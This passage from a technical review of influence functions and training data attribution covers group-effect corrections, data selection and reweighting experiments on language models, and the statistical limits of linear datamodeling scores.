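| 152M, before it could do the arithmetic | 100 | 512 | 0.99 |
| 152M, as the skill appeared | 100 | 512 | 0.86 |
| 152M, as the skill developed | 100 | 512 | 0.99 |
| 152M, with the skill mostly present | 100 | 512 | 0.99 |
| 86M | 100 | 256 | 0.57 to 0.94 |
| 86M | 200 | 256 | 0.28 |
| 86M | 400 | 256 | −0.08 |

Batch size seems to matter as well as window length. A window with 64 sequences per step had an LDS of only 0.08, but it also had more steps, because the researchers kept the amount of data fixed. They did not run a test to separate the effect of batch size from that of the number of steps.

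The researchers trained some models in a way closer to fine-tuning. They pretrained two 86M models without arithmetic, one on web text and one on code, then trained each on arithmetic alone for 800 steps. MAGIC reached an LDS of 0.995 and 0.996 in windows within this arithmetic phase. It also scored at least 0.99 in three windows in 152M models with a similar separate phase. But the 86M windows covered only 25 steps each, so these results don't show that MAGIC would have worked over all 800.

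A step limit found when training from scratch can't be applied directly to fine-tuning. MAGIC failed after 400 steps in a model being trained from scratch, but it worked for GPT-2 over about 288 steps at a higher peak learning rate, probably because starting from a pretrained model tends to make training smoother. A developer with a run of several thousand steps should check the scores against a few retrained models before relying on them, or differentiate through only a shorter final part of the run, which gives no information about the influence of data used earlier.

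### Applying the scores to another run

Even accurate scores may apply only to the run that produced them. In *MathaMAGICal*, block rankings from different runs had correlations of at most 0.09, though broader patterns were more stable. For instance, worked examples and simple arithmetic facts were repeatedly overrepresented among both the most helpful and the most harmful scores.

Ilyas and Engstrom point out that averaging exact scores over many seeds would predict the average outcome of training. This could take a lot of computation. If scores from two single runs correlate at 0.08, two separate averages would each need about 46 runs to correlate at 0.8. Each run also needs a backward pass for every query.

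Fine-tuning runs may agree more closely than this, because they all start from the same pretrained parameters and often stay close to them. None of these experiments measured agreement between seeds for language models fine-tuned from a shared checkpoint.

A recorded run can also provide scores for texts it didn't include. Engstrom and colleagues give each candidate text a tiny weight at one chosen step and differentiate with respect to that weight. The derivative estimates how adding a small amount of the text at that step would have changed the result of the completed run.

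Before any fine-tuning, the same approach gives only a scaled version of GradSim. If every example has a weight of zero, plain gradient descent leaves the parameters at the pretrained checkpoint, and every factor in the product is the identity matrix. The derivative with respect to an example's weight is then the dot product of the query gradient and the training gradient, multiplied by minus the sum of the learning rates at the steps that use the example. To improve on GradSim, a developer needs an estimate of how the other examples will change the parameters, for instance from a short trial run.

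## Predicting the effect of whole groups of training data

Developers usually need to predict the effect of a group of examples rather than a single one, such as when they choose between datasets or decide whether to drop a source. A fine-tuning set is also a group of examples trained on together. Whichever method produces the influence scores, the usual way to predict a group's effect is to add up the scores of its members. These predictions can be badly wrong, even for very small models.

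### Effects that don't add up

In the earlier example of fitting one number to the data 1, 2, 3 and 6, the best fit is 3. The classical formula predicts that removing the 1 shifts the fit by +0.5 and removing the 6 shifts it by −0.75, so the predicted shift for removing both is their sum, −0.25. The real shift is −0.5, because the mean of the remaining points, 2 and 3, is 2.5.

More accurate single scores would not fix this. Removing only the 1 shifts the fit by +0.67, and removing only the 6 shifts it by −1. Even these exact effects add up to only −0.33, which is still too small.

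The table lists every pair, along with the change in loss on a held-out point at 2. The slope of that loss is 1 at the fitted value, so the summed prediction is the same for the shift and the change in loss.

| Pair removed | Summed prediction | Real shift | Real change in held-out loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | +0.75 | +1.5 | +2.63 |
| 1 and 3 | +0.5 | +1 | +1.5 |
| 2 and 3 | +0.25 | +0.5 | +0.63 |
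| 1 and 6 | −0.25 | −0.5 | −0.38 |
| 2 and 6 | −0.5 | −1 | −0.5 |
| 3 and 6 | −0.75 | −1.5 | −0.38 |

One cause of the error is that changing the data also changes the curvature of the training loss. The four points contribute equally to the curvature, so removing two of them cuts it in half, and the same gradient then moves the fit twice as far.

Another cause is the size of the total step. Removing 3 and 6 moves the fit from 3 to 1.5, past the held-out point. The held-out loss falls and then rises along the way, which a straight line can't reproduce.

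The third cause is redundancy between examples. Suppose a parameter b stores a fact that only two training texts contain. Each text has the loss ½(b − 1)², and a weak penalty of 0.05 · b² pulls b towards 0. The best fit is b = 0.952. Removing one text lowers b only to 0.909, because the other text still pulls it towards 1. Removing both lowers b to 0, a fall of 0.952. Adding the influence predictions for the two texts gives a fall of only 0.045, about 21 times too small.

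Forecasts made before training have the opposite problem. With neither text in the training data, b is 0 and only the weak penalty supplies curvature. The formula then predicts that adding each text will raise b by 10 and adding both will raise it by 20, but adding both actually raises it by 0.952.

These errors should be smaller in very short runs. A single step of plain gradient descent is a sum of the examples' gradients, so their effects on the parameters add exactly. Interactions begin with the second step, because its gradients depend on the parameters the first step produced.

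### Why groups can rank well when sizes are wrong

Every real shift in the table is exactly twice the predicted one, so the predictions rank the shifts perfectly. Something similar happens when random subsets are removed from a large dataset. A random half resembles the half that remains, so removing it lowers the curvature by roughly the same proportion in every direction that many examples share. If all the predictions are too small by about the same factor, the error doesn't show up in a rank correlation.

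Summed influence scores can correlate strongly with the effects of retraining but still be far off in size. Choi, Heo and colleagues (2026) point out in *Groups Don't Move as One* that Koh and three coauthors had already observed this in 2019.

The factor is no longer the same across groups when they contain different kinds of text. Removing every legal document from a fine-tuning set removes nearly all the curvature in directions that only legal text uses, but leaves it unchanged in most other directions. In the example with two texts, the factor was 21. A high linear datamodeling score (LDS) on random halves therefore doesn't show that a method can predict what happens when a developer removes a whole source.

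Groups are also harder to rank by their effect on held-out loss than by how much they shift the parameters. In the table, the summed scores predict that removing 3 and 6 will lower the loss most, but removing 2 and 6 lowers it more.

### Allowing for the curve of the held-out loss

In May 2026, Heo, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution*, proposed a correction for large steps. Write u for the sum of H⁻¹∇m over the members of the group, so that removing the group moves the parameters by about u/n. The usual estimate treats the query's loss as a straight line along this movement. The new one treats it as a parabola:

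predicted change = (1/n) · ∇qᵀu + (1/(2n²)) · uᵀH_q u

H_q is the Hessian of the query's loss. The first term is the familiar sum of influence scores, multiplied by −1/n. The second term is a sum over all pairs of members, and each pair a, b contributes in proportion to

κ(a, b) = u_aᵀ H_q u_b

where u_a and u_b are the two examples' own contributions to u. This is positive if the two examples push the query's loss in similar ways.

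Adding a group instead of removing it changes the sign of the first term but not the second. If the query's loss curves upwards, the second term always raises the predicted loss, so it reduces the expected benefit of a group whose members all do the same thing.

For a simple classifier with labels 0 and 1, κ has an intuitive form. If y is an example's label and p is the model's predicted probability of label 1,

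κ(a, b) = (p_a − y_a)(p_b − y_b) · (similarity of a and b)

Two similar examples with the same label give a positive κ, since the second adds little to the first. If their labels differ, κ is negative, because together they indicate where the model's boundary should be.

Heo and colleagues tested the new estimate on six combinations of dataset and model, four with images and two with tables of numbers. All the models were trained from scratch. They computed the scores after training, removed groups of similar examples (usually 400 per group), retrained, and measured the change in average test loss. In all six cases, the new estimate had the highest rank correlation with the measured changes, up to 0.67 higher than the plain sum's.

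Part of this large gain may come from using the average test loss as the target. A well-trained model is often close to a minimum of that loss, where the slope is nearly zero and the curvature matters most. The gain could be much smaller for a single query whose loss has a steep slope.

The correction also leaves the estimated movement of the parameters unchanged, so it can't fix the error in the example with two redundant texts. For a query with the loss ½(b − 1)², the plain sum predicts that removing both texts raises the loss by 0.002. The interaction term increases this prediction to 0.003, but the actual rise is 0.499.

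### Allowing for curvature that leaves with the data

In October 2026, Choi and colleagues published a correction that addresses the movement itself. They start from the observation that a sum hides differences within the group, since a total near zero may mean either that no member has much effect or that large effects cancel.

They prove that the summed estimate is the centre of a cloud of points, one per group member, when the damped Gauss-Newton matrix G defines distance. They measure the cloud's spread by its Bregman information, which for a particular query equals half the variance of the members' influence scores. In their tests, the summed estimate tended to have larger errors for groups with more spread.

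The correction has four steps:

1. Estimate how removing each member alone would move the parameters, as (1/n) · G⁻¹∇m.
2. Divide the group into k clusters with similar gradients, and add up the movements within each cluster to get δ₁ to δ_k. The sum of these is still the standard estimate.
3. Write the total movement as δ = α₁δ₁ + … + α_kδ_k, and find the weights α that minimise

   ½ · δᵀGδ − (1/n) · Σ ∇mᵀδ − (1/(2n)) · δᵀG_S δ

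The sum runs over the group, and G_S is the sum of its members' curvature matrices. The fourth step is to multiply δ by the query's gradient.

The last term in step 3 subtracts the curvature that disappears with the removed data. Without it, the best weights are all 1 and the estimate stays the same. With one cluster, the method can only scale the original estimate up or down, while more clusters let it scale each part of the group by a different amount.

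The two corrections address different errors, as the removal of 1 and 6 from the four numbers shows. The held-out point is at 2.

| Estimate | Shift of the fit | Change in held-out loss |
|---|---|---|
| Summed scores | −0.25 | −0.25 |
| With the curve of the held-out loss | −0.25 | −0.22 |
| With the changed training curvature, one cluster | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| With both | −0.5 | −0.375 |
| Real | −0.5 | −0.375 |

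Here, adding only the interaction term makes the prediction slightly worse, because the two errors in the sum had partly cancelled each other. Combining corrections is less straightforward in a neural network. When Heo and colleagues added a correction for parameter movement that Basu, You and Feizi had proposed in 2020, the correlation either hardly changed or fell substantially.

Choi and colleagues tested their method on three image classifiers, without fine-tuning, and computed its estimates after training. They removed random groups of training data and measured R², the share of the variation in loss changes that the predictions explain. They didn't rescale the predictions, so predicting changes that are too large or too small lowers R².

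| Model | Data removed | R² with one cluster | R² with two clusters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, dogs and fish | 30% | 0.891 | 0.945 |
| Small network, handwritten digits | 10% | 0.993 | 0.995 |
| ResNet-9, CIFAR-10 | 1% | 0.965 | 0.975 |

The version with one cluster already had a higher R² than the plain sum on all three models. However, this test compared the predictions with the proximal Bregman response function (PBRF), not with retraining. It leaves out the three large gaps that Bae and colleagues found between the PBRF and retraining, so the high scores don't show that the correction predicts what a retrained model would do.

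Neither group of researchers compared its predictions with the measured held-out loss of a fine-tuned language model.

### Choosing data by score

Fine-tuning a large model on 100 random subsets takes a lot of computation, so many researchers use a coarser test. They score a pool of candidate examples, fine-tune on the best-scoring ones, and compare the result with fine-tuning on an equally large random selection. In an early attempt, Kocijan and Bowman reported in 2020 that influence functions did not seem to predict which examples are useful in transfer learning, where a model learns one task before moving on to another.

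Redundancy is one reason why such attempts fail. The examples with the best individual scores often resemble each other, so a selection of them may contain the same lesson many times. Heo and colleagues avoid this by choosing examples one at a time. If S is the set chosen so far, they add the example m with the lowest value of

−(1/n) · ∇qᵀu_m + (1/n²) · u_SᵀH_q u_m + (1/(2n²)) · u_mᵀH_q u_m

The middle term penalises overlap with examples already in S.

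They applied this to the language model Llama-3.1-8B and a pool of about 270,000 instruction examples. They first fine-tuned low-rank adapters on a random 5% of the pool and computed the scores from that trial model. For each of seven tasks, they then selected 5% of the pool and fine-tuned the original pretrained model on it. The scores were therefore forecasts of the final run, based on a short trial run. The table gives the results for school mathematics (GSM8K) and the average over all seven tasks, with five random seeds.

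| Selection method | School mathematics | Average of seven tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 46.8 | 63.0 |
| Summed influence | 19.4 | 57.3 |
| LESS (gradient cosine) | 41.8 | 61.2 |
| RDS+ (similar internal representations) | 58.4 | 61.1 |
| NV-Embed (similar text embeddings) | 58.0 | 61.8 |
| Interaction-aware influence | 52.7 | 66.9 |

Selecting by summed influence did worse than choosing at random on six of the seven tasks. Interaction-aware selection used the same checkpoint and gradients, yet it beat random choice on all seven. This is good evidence that redundancy, rather than poor individual scores, caused most of the summed method's poor performance. Accounting for interactions added only about 50 seconds per task.

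The Llama experiment measured accuracy and similar task scores, but a smaller experiment measured held-out loss. The researchers selected images of digits and clothing from pools of 5,000 and trained small networks from scratch on each selection. Selection by summed influence again did worse than random choice, because at small sizes it picked images from only a few classes. Networks trained on the interaction-aware selection had the lowest test loss.

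### Selecting data during the run

A developer can also choose data while fine-tuning is under way, when the scores need to predict only a few steps ahead. Deng and colleagues draw a batch of candidates at each step and score each candidate m by

∇qᵀδ_K

where δ_K is the predicted difference in the parameters K steps after leaving m out. They train on the candidates whose omission would raise the held-out loss most. With K = 0, the score covers only the immediate effect. With K equal to all the remaining steps, it covers the whole run, which in practice requires finishing one run and then starting again with the selected data.

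A larger K includes more of an example's later effects but accumulates more approximation error. For a small digit classifier trained from scratch, the best K was 5 at a learning rate of 0.01, 10 at 0.001 and 25 at 0.0001. This agrees with the earlier finding that the errors grow with the learning rate.

The researchers also fine-tuned Llama 3.2-1B on 1% of Tulu 3, a collection of instruction data. They scored the candidates on 16 examples from a question-answering dataset and measured perplexity on its full test set. The table reports the natural log of perplexity, which is the average NLL. The methods that select data during fine-tuning used K = 2.

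| Method | All parameters, half the data kept | All parameters, 80% kept | Adapters, half kept | Adapters, 80% kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TracIn, after a full run | 0.77 | 0.78 | 0.67 | 0.65 |
| SGD-influence, during the run | 0.71 | 0.72 | 0.59 | 0.63 |
| AdamW-influence, after a full run | 0.67 | 0.66 | 0.62 | 0.63 |
| AdamW-influence, during the run | 0.63 | 0.66 | 0.57 | 0.62 |

This is one of the few selection experiments that measured held-out loss after fine-tuning a language model. Matching the influence formula to the optimizer lowered the loss in all four settings. But the experiment had no random-selection baseline, so it doesn't show whether any of the influence methods chose better data than chance would. This is a serious omission, because summed influence did so badly against random selection on Llama-3.1-8B.

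### Removing harmful reasoning examples

Random choice also matters for judging how much a training run varies by chance. *Influence Functions for Efficient Data Selection in Reasoning* describes a test in which researchers fine-tuned Llama-3-8B on a full dataset of worked solutions to mathematics problems. They averaged each training example's influence over the questions that fine-tuning had changed from wrong to right, and separately over those it had changed from right to wrong. They then removed the 10% of examples that ranked worst on both averages and fine-tuned again from the original model.

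Accuracy on school mathematics was 81.1% after this selection, 78.4% after removing a random 10%, and 77.2% with the full dataset. On two harder sets of competition problems, the gains over random removal were only 0.15 and 0.6 percentage points. The researchers trained only one model per setting.

Deleting a random 10% of the data should do little, yet it raised accuracy by 1.2 percentage points on school mathematics, by 1.8 on one set of competition problems and by 2.8 on the other. If chance alone can produce changes of this size, the advantage of influence-based selection on the competition problems is not evidence that the method works, and its advantage on school mathematics needs more runs to confirm. Data selected with Llama also gave no consistent benefit when used to fine-tune a model from a different family, Qwen2.5-Math-7B.

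### Reweighting data towards a target

One can also change the weight of every example, instead of deleting some, to push several held-out losses in chosen directions at once. *Patterning in Practice* (Wang, Donoway and Murfet, 2026) did this with a reward model, which scores a chatbot's answers and is used to train the chatbot. Reward models learn from pairs of answers, one of which people preferred, and the loss is the NLL of that preference. Because the preferred answer is often the longer one, these models tend to overrate long answers.

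The method, called patterning, relies on susceptibilities. For a held-out loss q and a training pair with loss m, the susceptibility is

χ = −Cov(q, m − average training loss)

over a local posterior around the trained model. This is the Bayesian influence function (BIF) with one change. Subtracting the average training loss means that χ describes moving weight onto one pair from all the others, so that the total weight stays the same.

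1. Train the reward model and estimate χ by sampling nearby parameters. The result is a matrix with one row per held-out loss and one column per training pair.
2. Choose a target dμ, which lists the desired change in each held-out loss.
3. Compute s = χ⁺dμ, where χ⁺ is the pseudo-inverse. This gives the smallest set of weight changes that reaches the target, if the response is linear.
4. Give training pair j the weight 1 + α · s_j, where α sets the strength, and train again from the start.

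Suppose there is one held-out loss and three training pairs, with susceptibilities of −2, 0 and 2. For a target loss change of −1, the pseudo-inverse gives weight changes of 0.25, 0 and −0.25. The predicted effect is −2 × 0.25 + 2 × (−0.25) = −1. If a weight becomes negative, the researchers swap the preferred and rejected answers and use the weight's absolute value.

They fine-tuned Gemma 2 9B, a 9-billion-parameter language model, on 74,508 pairs. The held-out losses came from RM-Bench, a test with three levels. On the Easy level, the better answer is longer or more elaborately formatted. On the Normal level, both answers have the same style, and on the Hard level, the worse answer is the more elaborate one. The target was to raise the Easy loss by 2, lower the Normal loss by 1 and lower the Hard loss by 2. A more detailed version set separate targets for five kinds of question. The table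 gives accuracy in percent, averaged over five seeds.

| Training data | Easy | Normal | Hard | RM-Bench overall | RewardBench 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original weights | 87.6 | 70.6 | 42.4 | 66.9 | 77.4 |
| Patterning, 3 targets | 73.6 | 69.1 | 56.6 | 66.4 | 76.0 |
| Patterning, 15 targets | 82.0 | 71.2 | 52.6 | 68.6 | 73.1 |

The gain of 14.2 percentage points on the Hard level is large compared with the variation between seeds, and it doesn't come simply from giving less weight to long answers. When the researchers reweighted the pairs by length alone, accuracy on the Hard level rose above accuracy on the Easy level, and the score on RewardBench 2, a separate test, fell much more. The weights computed for the 9B model also worked for Gemma models with 2 and 27 billion parameters.

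The result is much weaker as a prediction of loss, because the method found a useful direction but its linear formula did not predict the size of the change. Wang and colleagues say that their weight changes may be too large for the formula, and they chose α and the target by trying several values. With the chosen α, the formula implies a change roughly equal to the target, so the Normal loss should fall by about 1. Such a fall is hardly possible, since random guessing between two answers gives a loss of only 0.69. Accuracy on the Normal level dropped slightly.

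The three averages also combined very different results. On chat questions, accuracy at the Hard level rose from 29.9% to 65.9%, but on programming questions it rose only from 29.1% to 29.4%. On sensitive questions that the model should answer, accuracy at the Easy level fell from 96.3% to 52.2%. The researchers traced most of this drop to a small class of training pairs in which the rejected answer was a short refusal, and confirmed the explanation by changing how they treated those pairs.

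### Scoring data by a concept instead of a loss

Sometimes the aim is to change a general trait, such as flattery, that no single text represents well. Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Influence*, replace the query's loss with the strength of a concept inside the model. They take a direction v among the internal activations of one layer, for example one that separates malicious answers from ordinary ones. The concept's strength on a test input is f = vᵀa, where a is the vector of activations. With the sign convention used here, the score of a training example is

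−∇fᵀ H⁻¹ ∇m

A positive score means that giving the example more weight strengthens the concept.

The researchers then simplify the formula by ignoring curvature and how each input's activations depend on the parameters. The simplified formula measures how closely v matches the direction in which training would push the activations. They approximate that direction by comparing the activations for the training answer with those for the model's own answer to the same prompt. The simplest version uses only the activations for the training answer. Scoring 1,000 examples took 1,170 seconds with the full method, 142 with the comparison and 57 with the simplest version. Ordinary influence functions took 1,161 seconds.

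Kowal and colleagues tested the scores on narrow datasets, such as bad medical advice, that make a model broadly malicious. Half of each dataset was harmless. They fine-tuned adapters for Qwen2.5-7B on each dataset, scored the examples, removed those with the highest scores and fine-tuned again. Another language model rated how malicious the answers were, from 0 to 100. Removing the top examples substantially lowered the rating in every setting, and the full concept method did best on all four datasets. The faster versions matched ordinary influence functions in many cases.

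This supports using influence scores to filter data. But neither the scores nor the ratings involve the NLL of held-out text, so the experiment provides no evidence about whether influence scores can predict it.

### Why good selection doesn't require accurate predictions

Scores that are nearly useless for predicting the effect of any single example can still select a group that clearly beats a random one. Suppose that scores and true effects both follow a bell curve and have a correlation of just 0.2, so that the scores account for only 4% of the variation in true effects. The best 5% of examples by score would still have an average true effect 0.41 standard deviations better than the pool's. In a random selection of 13,534 examples, the size that Heo and colleagues used, the average would rarely differ from the pool's by more than 0.02 standard deviations.

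Like a rank correlation, simple selection by score is unaffected by errors in the size of the scores that leave their order unchanged. Scores can also select useful data for reasons that have little to do with influence on the query, such as picking out corrupted text or answers in the right format.

A failed selection does not prove that the individual influence scores are wrong. On Llama-3.1-8B, summed influence scores did worse than random selection, but they became useful once the selection took overlap into account.

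The usual design, which compares only the top-scoring group with a random one, would be far more informative if it covered the whole range of scores. A researcher can form perhaps ten groups of equal size across that range, fine-tune on each with several seeds, and record the held-out NLL. Plotting the measured changes against the predicted ones then shows whether the relationship holds across the range and whether the predicted changes are the right size. Some of the groups should be natural ones, such as all the texts from one source, because random groups hide the errors that redundancy causes.

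### When behaviour changes but NLL doesn't

Most selection experiments report accuracy or some other measure of behaviour, which can change without a matching change in NLL. A model that must choose between two answers gives the one it considers more probable, so only crossing 50% matters:

| Probability of the correct answer, before and after | Change in NLL | Answer before and after |
|---|---|---|
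| 0.49 to 0.51 | −0.04 | Wrong, then right |
| 0.10 to 0.45 | −1.50 | Wrong both times |
| 0.99 to 0.55 | +0.59 | Right both times |

Accuracy can even rise while the average NLL gets worse. Suppose a model gives the correct answer a probability of 0.45 on each of two questions. It gets both wrong, with an average NLL of 0.80. After fine-tuning, the probabilities are 0.90 and 0.01. The model now gets one question right, but the average NLL has risen to 2.36 because the model is so confident in its wrong answer to the other.

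Longer answers widen the gap. The NLL of a reference answer is computed with the correct earlier tokens at every step. When the model writes its own answer, it continues from whatever it has already written, so an early choice can decide the rest. Whether an answer begins with "Sorry" or "Sure" may determine whether the model refuses, but in a 500-token reference answer that word has a weight of only 1/500 in the average.

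Learning a better solution method can also leave the NLL unchanged or raise it. If fine-tuning teaches a model to solve equations differently from the reference solutions, more of its answers may be correct even though the reference solutions have become less probable.

A developer who cares about behaviour should therefore measure it directly, and record the NLL of the reference answers in the same runs. If the NLL changes as predicted but behaviour doesn't change with it, the influence estimate was accurate but the query was a poor proxy for the behaviour. If behaviour improves but the NLL doesn't change as predicted, the data selection worked for some other reason.

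## Judging how much a reported correlation shows

A linear datamodeling score (LDS) of 0.2 could result from a poor influence estimate, retrained models that differ mostly by chance, or an unlucky draw of subsets. Readers can rarely tell which from published tables, but a few simple calculations help.

### Seed noise limits every score

Suppose an estimate perfectly predicts a query's average loss after training on each subset. Its correlation with the measured losses will still be below 1, because each measured loss is that average plus seed noise. The noise is unrelated to the prediction, so it leaves the covariance unchanged but makes the measurements more variable. The highest reachable correlation is therefore

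cap = √( signal variance / (signal variance + noise variance / R) )

where R is the number of runs averaged for each subset. The signal variance is how much the average loss differs between subsets, and the noise variance is how much the loss differs between runs on the same subset.

If the noise variance is four times the signal variance, even a perfect estimate can reach an expected correlation of only √(1/5), or about 0.45, with one run per subset. Averaging ten runs raises this maximum to about 0.85. A correlation of 0.40 is therefore close to the maximum with one run but less than half of it with ten. Noise reduces the correlation of an imperfect estimate by the same proportion, so one that would reach 0.60 without noise reaches only 0.27 with one run. These are Pearson correlations. The corresponding Spearman maximums are slightly lower, at about 0.43 and 0.83.

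*Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution* reports this noise for three models. Each model was retrained at least 20 times on each of at least 300 random halves of its data. The formula gives the last two columns of the table.

| Experiment | Noise variance ÷ signal variance | Cap with 1 run | Cap with 5 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-9 from scratch, CIFAR-10 images | 3.43 | 0.48 | 0.77 |
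| GPT-2 fine-tuned, Wikipedia text | 0.39 | 0.85 | 0.96 |
| BERT fine-tuned, question answering | 0.19 | 0.92 | 0.98 |

Fine-tuning was much less noisy than training from scratch, probably because every run starts from the same pretrained parameters. Seed noise therefore explains less of a low LDS after fine-tuning. On the fine-tuned GPT-2, EK-FAC scores averaged over ten models and computed after training reached an LDS of 0.464 with five runs per subset. Removing the remaining noise would raise this only to about 0.48, so most of the gap from a perfect score comes from error in the EK-FAC estimate.

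These ratios apply only to random halves of the data. Removing 1% of the data produces about 1/25 as much signal variance, and if the noise stays the same, the cap for GPT-2 with one run falls from 0.85 to 0.30. Replaying one recorded run with its randomness fixed avoids most of this noise. Deng and colleagues found that the remaining errors from rounding and hardware were small.

### Estimating the cap from repeated runs

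Two runs per subset are enough to estimate the cap:

1. Fine-tune on each subset at least twice, with different seeds.
2. For each subset, compute the variance of the query's loss between runs. The average over subsets is the noise variance.
3. Average the runs for each subset, and compute the variance of these averages across subsets.
4. Subtract the noise variance divided by R. The remainder is the signal variance.

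Suppose the noise variance is 0.0004 for a single run and the two-run averages have a variance of 0.0003. Averaging two runs halves the noise variance to 0.0002, which leaves a signal variance of 0.0001. The cap on the correlation is then √(0.0001/0.0003), or about 0.58. Dividing an observed correlation of 0.30 by this cap gives 0.52, an estimate of what the correlation would be without seed noise.

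A quicker way to estimate the cap on the correlation is to correlate the losses from each subset's first run with those from its second, across subsets, and take the square root. If the two sets of losses correlate at 0.2, the cap for one run is about 0.45.

The correction removes a bias but adds no information, so the standard error grows with the estimate. If the observed correlation of 0.30 has a standard error of 0.10, the corrected value of 0.52 has a standard error of at least 0.17. When the signal is very small, its estimated variance can be negative, and then no useful correction is possible. Correcting can still greatly reduce the training needed. In the three experiments above, two runs per subset reproduced the usual five-run score as accurately with a half to a fifth as many training runs.

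The corrected score is better for comparing influence methods, but the uncorrected score for single runs is more useful to a developer who will fine-tune only once, since the noise will affect that run too.

Influence scores are also noisy, because they depend on the checkpoint and sometimes on random sampling. Averaging scores over several checkpoints reduces this noise, and the same kind of formula describes the improvement. The researchers could usually use two sets of scores to predict the LDS of a larger average to within 0.008. A method that averages ten checkpoints therefore has an advantage over one that uses a single checkpoint, even if their influence formulas are equally good.

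### Sampling error from too few subsets

A rank correlation over n independent subsets has a standard error of about 1/√(n − 1) when the true correlation is near zero. For one query, this gives:

| Subsets | Standard error |
|---|---|
| 12 | 0.30 |
| 48 | 0.15 |
| 100 | 0.10 |
| 400 | 0.05 |

With 12 subsets, a useless estimate can easily reach a correlation of 0.4 on a query by chance. The sampling error shrinks as the true correlation approaches 1, so a correlation of 0.99 over 48 subsets is precise.

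Small samples also pull the Spearman correlation slightly towards zero. For weak correlations, the loss is about 1/(n + 1) of the true value, or 8% with 12 subsets and 1% with 100. The unbiased version is

((n + 1) · ρ − 3τ) / (n − 2)

where ρ is the Spearman correlation and τ is Kendall's correlation, the share of pairs of subsets that the two rankings place in the same order minus the share they place in opposite orders.

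### Many queries scored on the same models

Averaging over queries makes an LDS more precise than a single correlation, but by how much? If an estimate has no predictive power, the error in each query's correlation has a standard deviation of s = 1/√(n − 1). If c is the correlation between the errors of two queries, the average over Q queries has a standard error of

s · √( c + (1 − c)/Q )

With 100 subsets and 256 queries, the possible values differ by a factor of 16:

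| Correlation between queries' errors, c | Standard error of the LDS |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.006 |
| 0.05 | 0.023 |
| 0.2 | 0.045 |
| 0.5 | 0.071 |
| 1 | 0.100 |

Once c is above zero, adding queries soon stops helping. Only more retrained models can reduce the rest of the error.

The errors are related because the losses for all the queries come from the same retrained model. A subset's share of clean text or an unusual data order can shift many losses together. For an estimate with no predictive power, c is the correlation across subsets between two queries' predictions, multiplied by the correlation between their measured losses. If these correlations are 0.4 and 0.5, c is 0.2. Anyone with the raw results can compute c for every pair of queries.

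There seems to be little dependence between queries for the CIFAR-10 models above, probably because photographs of different things, such as frogs and trucks, depend on quite different training images. A single query's correlation over four subsets would be almost meaningless, but the LDS over 2,000 queries and the same number of subsets had a typical error of 3.2% of its value, with losses averaged over 40 runs and the correction for small samples.

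The arithmetic models in *MathaMAGICal*, trained from scratch, are at the other extreme because all the queries test the same skill. Lee and colleagues report p-values of 0.50 and 0.60 for their two full-run scores of about 0.2, computed after training. These match the p-values of a single correlation over 12 subsets, so the extra queries add no evidence. Fine-tuning on one kind of text and testing on similar text probably falls between the two extremes.

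### An interval that resamples both models and queries

A confidence interval should allow for a different set of retrained models and a different set of queries. The bootstrap does this by drawing new samples from the existing results:

1. Draw as many subsets as there were originally, with replacement. Keep all the runs on one subset together.
2. Draw queries in the same way. If several queries come from one article, draw whole articles.
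3. Recompute the LDS of each method, and the difference between methods, from the drawn rows and columns.
4. Repeat this several thousand times and take the range that contains the middle 95% of the results.

This tends to make the interval slightly too wide, which is safer than making it too narrow. Computing the difference within each draw matters because two methods tested on the same models share much of their random error. With 100 subsets, the difference between two weak methods on one query has a standard error of 0.14 if their predictions are unrelated, but 0.045 if their predictions correlate at 0.9.

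Published intervals usually cover only one of the two sources of variation. Bae and colleagues, who tested SOURCE with up to 2,000 queries, resampled the training subsets. *LoRIF* resamples the queries, so its intervals show how the score might change with other queries but not with other retrained models. Neither procedure accounts for the choice of checkpoint used to compute the influence scores. Accounting for it requires computing the scores from several trained models.

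### What the Pythia-14M scores can show

Kreer and colleagues report fine-tuning scores of 0.221 for EK-FAC, 0.198 for GradSim and 0.110 for the Bayesian influence function (BIF), all computed after fine-tuning. The standard deviations range from 0.109 to 0.125, but they don't state what these were calculated across. The table shows four possible interpretations, treating the methods' errors as independent. The third row assumes five repeats, as in the image experiment.

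| What the standard deviation describes | Standard error of the BIF's score | EK-FAC's lead over the BIF, in standard errors | EK-FAC's lead over GradSim, in standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spread over 256 independent queries | 0.007 | 10.6 | 2.2 |
| Spread over 100 subsets | 0.011 | 6.6 | 1.4 |
| Spread over 5 repeats of the experiment | 0.050 | 1.5 | 0.3 |
| Uncertainty of the score itself | 0.112 | 0.7 | 0.1 |

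So the same table could show that the BIF is clearly worse than EK-FAC, or it could show almost nothing, not even that the BIF does better than chance.

The reported spread of 0.11 seems most likely to be over queries. A single query's correlation over 100 subsets has a sampling error of about 0.10, so the scores would spread by nearly the reported amount even if every query had the same true correlation. The spread is also evidence about whether the researchers calculated the LDS across subsets or across queries. If they had correlated raw losses across queries, as in their printed equation, the result should hardly change from one subset to the next, because the same texts stay hard. A spread of 0.11 over subsets would then be surprising.

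A standard error of 0.007 is too small because the queries share 100 models. If c is 0.2, the standard error is about 0.045, which puts the BIF's score 2.4 standard errors above zero. EK-FAC's lead over the BIF is then probably real, but its 0.023 lead over GradSim is not established.

Seed noise is unlikely to explain why all three scores are low. Each subset had only one run, but if the noise ratio was similar to that of the fine-tuned GPT-2, noise would have capped the scores at about 0.85. A second run on every subset would check this with little compute, since each run took just eight steps. Publishing the 100 × 256 table of losses and each method's predictions would let readers calculate everything else.

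### Why the image scores varied between seeds

Kreer and colleagues repeated their image experiment with five seeds, training ResNet-9 from scratch and computing influence after training. The LDS varied strongly between seeds, but within each seed the BIF, EK-FAC and GradSim gave consistent results. The researchers suggest that either the LDS is not a reliable measure of influence methods, or influence functions in general don't capture the real effect of individual training examples.

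The second explanation doesn't fit the pattern very well, because if influence functions captured nothing, the scores should be close to zero for every seed. A more ordinary possibility is that the scores vary by seed because all the methods within a seed used the same trained checkpoint and the same 100 retrained models. An unusual checkpoint or set of retrained models would raise or lower all the scores for that seed together.

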